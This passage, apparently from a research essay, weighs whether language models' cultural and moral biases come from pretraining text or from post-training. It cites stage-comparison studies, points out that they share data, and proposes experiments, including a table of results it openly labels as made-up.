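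Pretraining most plausibly gives models a wide range of views, with some American emphasis, and post-training narrows that range. The base models already mentioned the United States often, and Llama's predictions varied most before post-training. Supervised fine-tuning then produced the largest changes in both the spread of predictions and the choice of countries. This narrowing could also explain why models show a stronger preference than any population does.

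Some evidence suggests that post-training can also determine which way a model leans. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Rozado in which finished chatbots leaned to the political left, while their base versions were comparatively neutral. But base models often answer inconsistently, and random answers can look neutral. The direction also varies, since post-training moved some of Borah and colleagues' models towards individual preference and others towards custom.

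The studies that separate the stages are also less independent than they seem. OLMo 2's post-training data came from Tulu 3, so the large effect of supervised fine-tuning in both families may reflect one collection of sample conversations. Zahraei and colleagues also used the OLMo and Tulu families to compare stages. Other companies' sample conversations might have a different effect.

None of these studies compared a model's default answers at every stage with those of many populations, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Ziaei told the models whose answers to predict, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted countries rather than measuring values. Any resemblance to Western people could therefore already have been present in the base model. Researchers could test this by asking each published version of Tulu 3 survey questions without naming a country. They could also give each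 version the car dilemmas. If the model's AMCE for sparing more rose from 0.55 to 0.95 during supervised fine-tuning, the exaggerated preference would come from that stage and not from Western authors' views.

### Two bodies of text, two kinds of post-training

To separate the two sources properly, researchers would need to pretrain otherwise identical models on text from different cultures, then give each model both kinds of post-training. The table shows made-up results for such an experiment. Each figure is the percentage of number dilemmas in which the model saves the larger group.

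| Pretraining text | American post-training | Japanese post-training |
|---|---|---|
| American | 95 | 80 |
| Japanese | 90 | 75 |

Here the pretraining text makes a 5-point difference and post-training makes a 15-point difference. The source claim would be partly true, but post-training would have three times the effect. Researchers who compared an American company's product with a Japanese company's would have only the top-left and bottom-right models. They would see a 20-point difference and couldn't tell how much of it came from each stage of training.

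Kan, He and colleagues (2026) made this more limited kind of comparison in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*. They found that Western models consistently prioritised values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favoured values such as harmony. Chinese and American models give similar survey answers, which is some reason to doubt this contrast. Even if the contrast is reliable, it could come from the pretraining text, the post-training or both.

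The full experiment would be expensive. It would also be hard to separate culture from language, since a model trained on Japanese text would differ from one trained on American text in both. Researchers could avoid this by using English text from American and Indian authors, though the two collections would need to be equally large and cover similar subjects. They would also need to train several models on each collection, because two training runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models. A cheaper version would take two copies of an existing base model and continue pretraining each on a different collection. This would probably underestimate the effect of the text, since both copies would keep much of what the base model had already learned.
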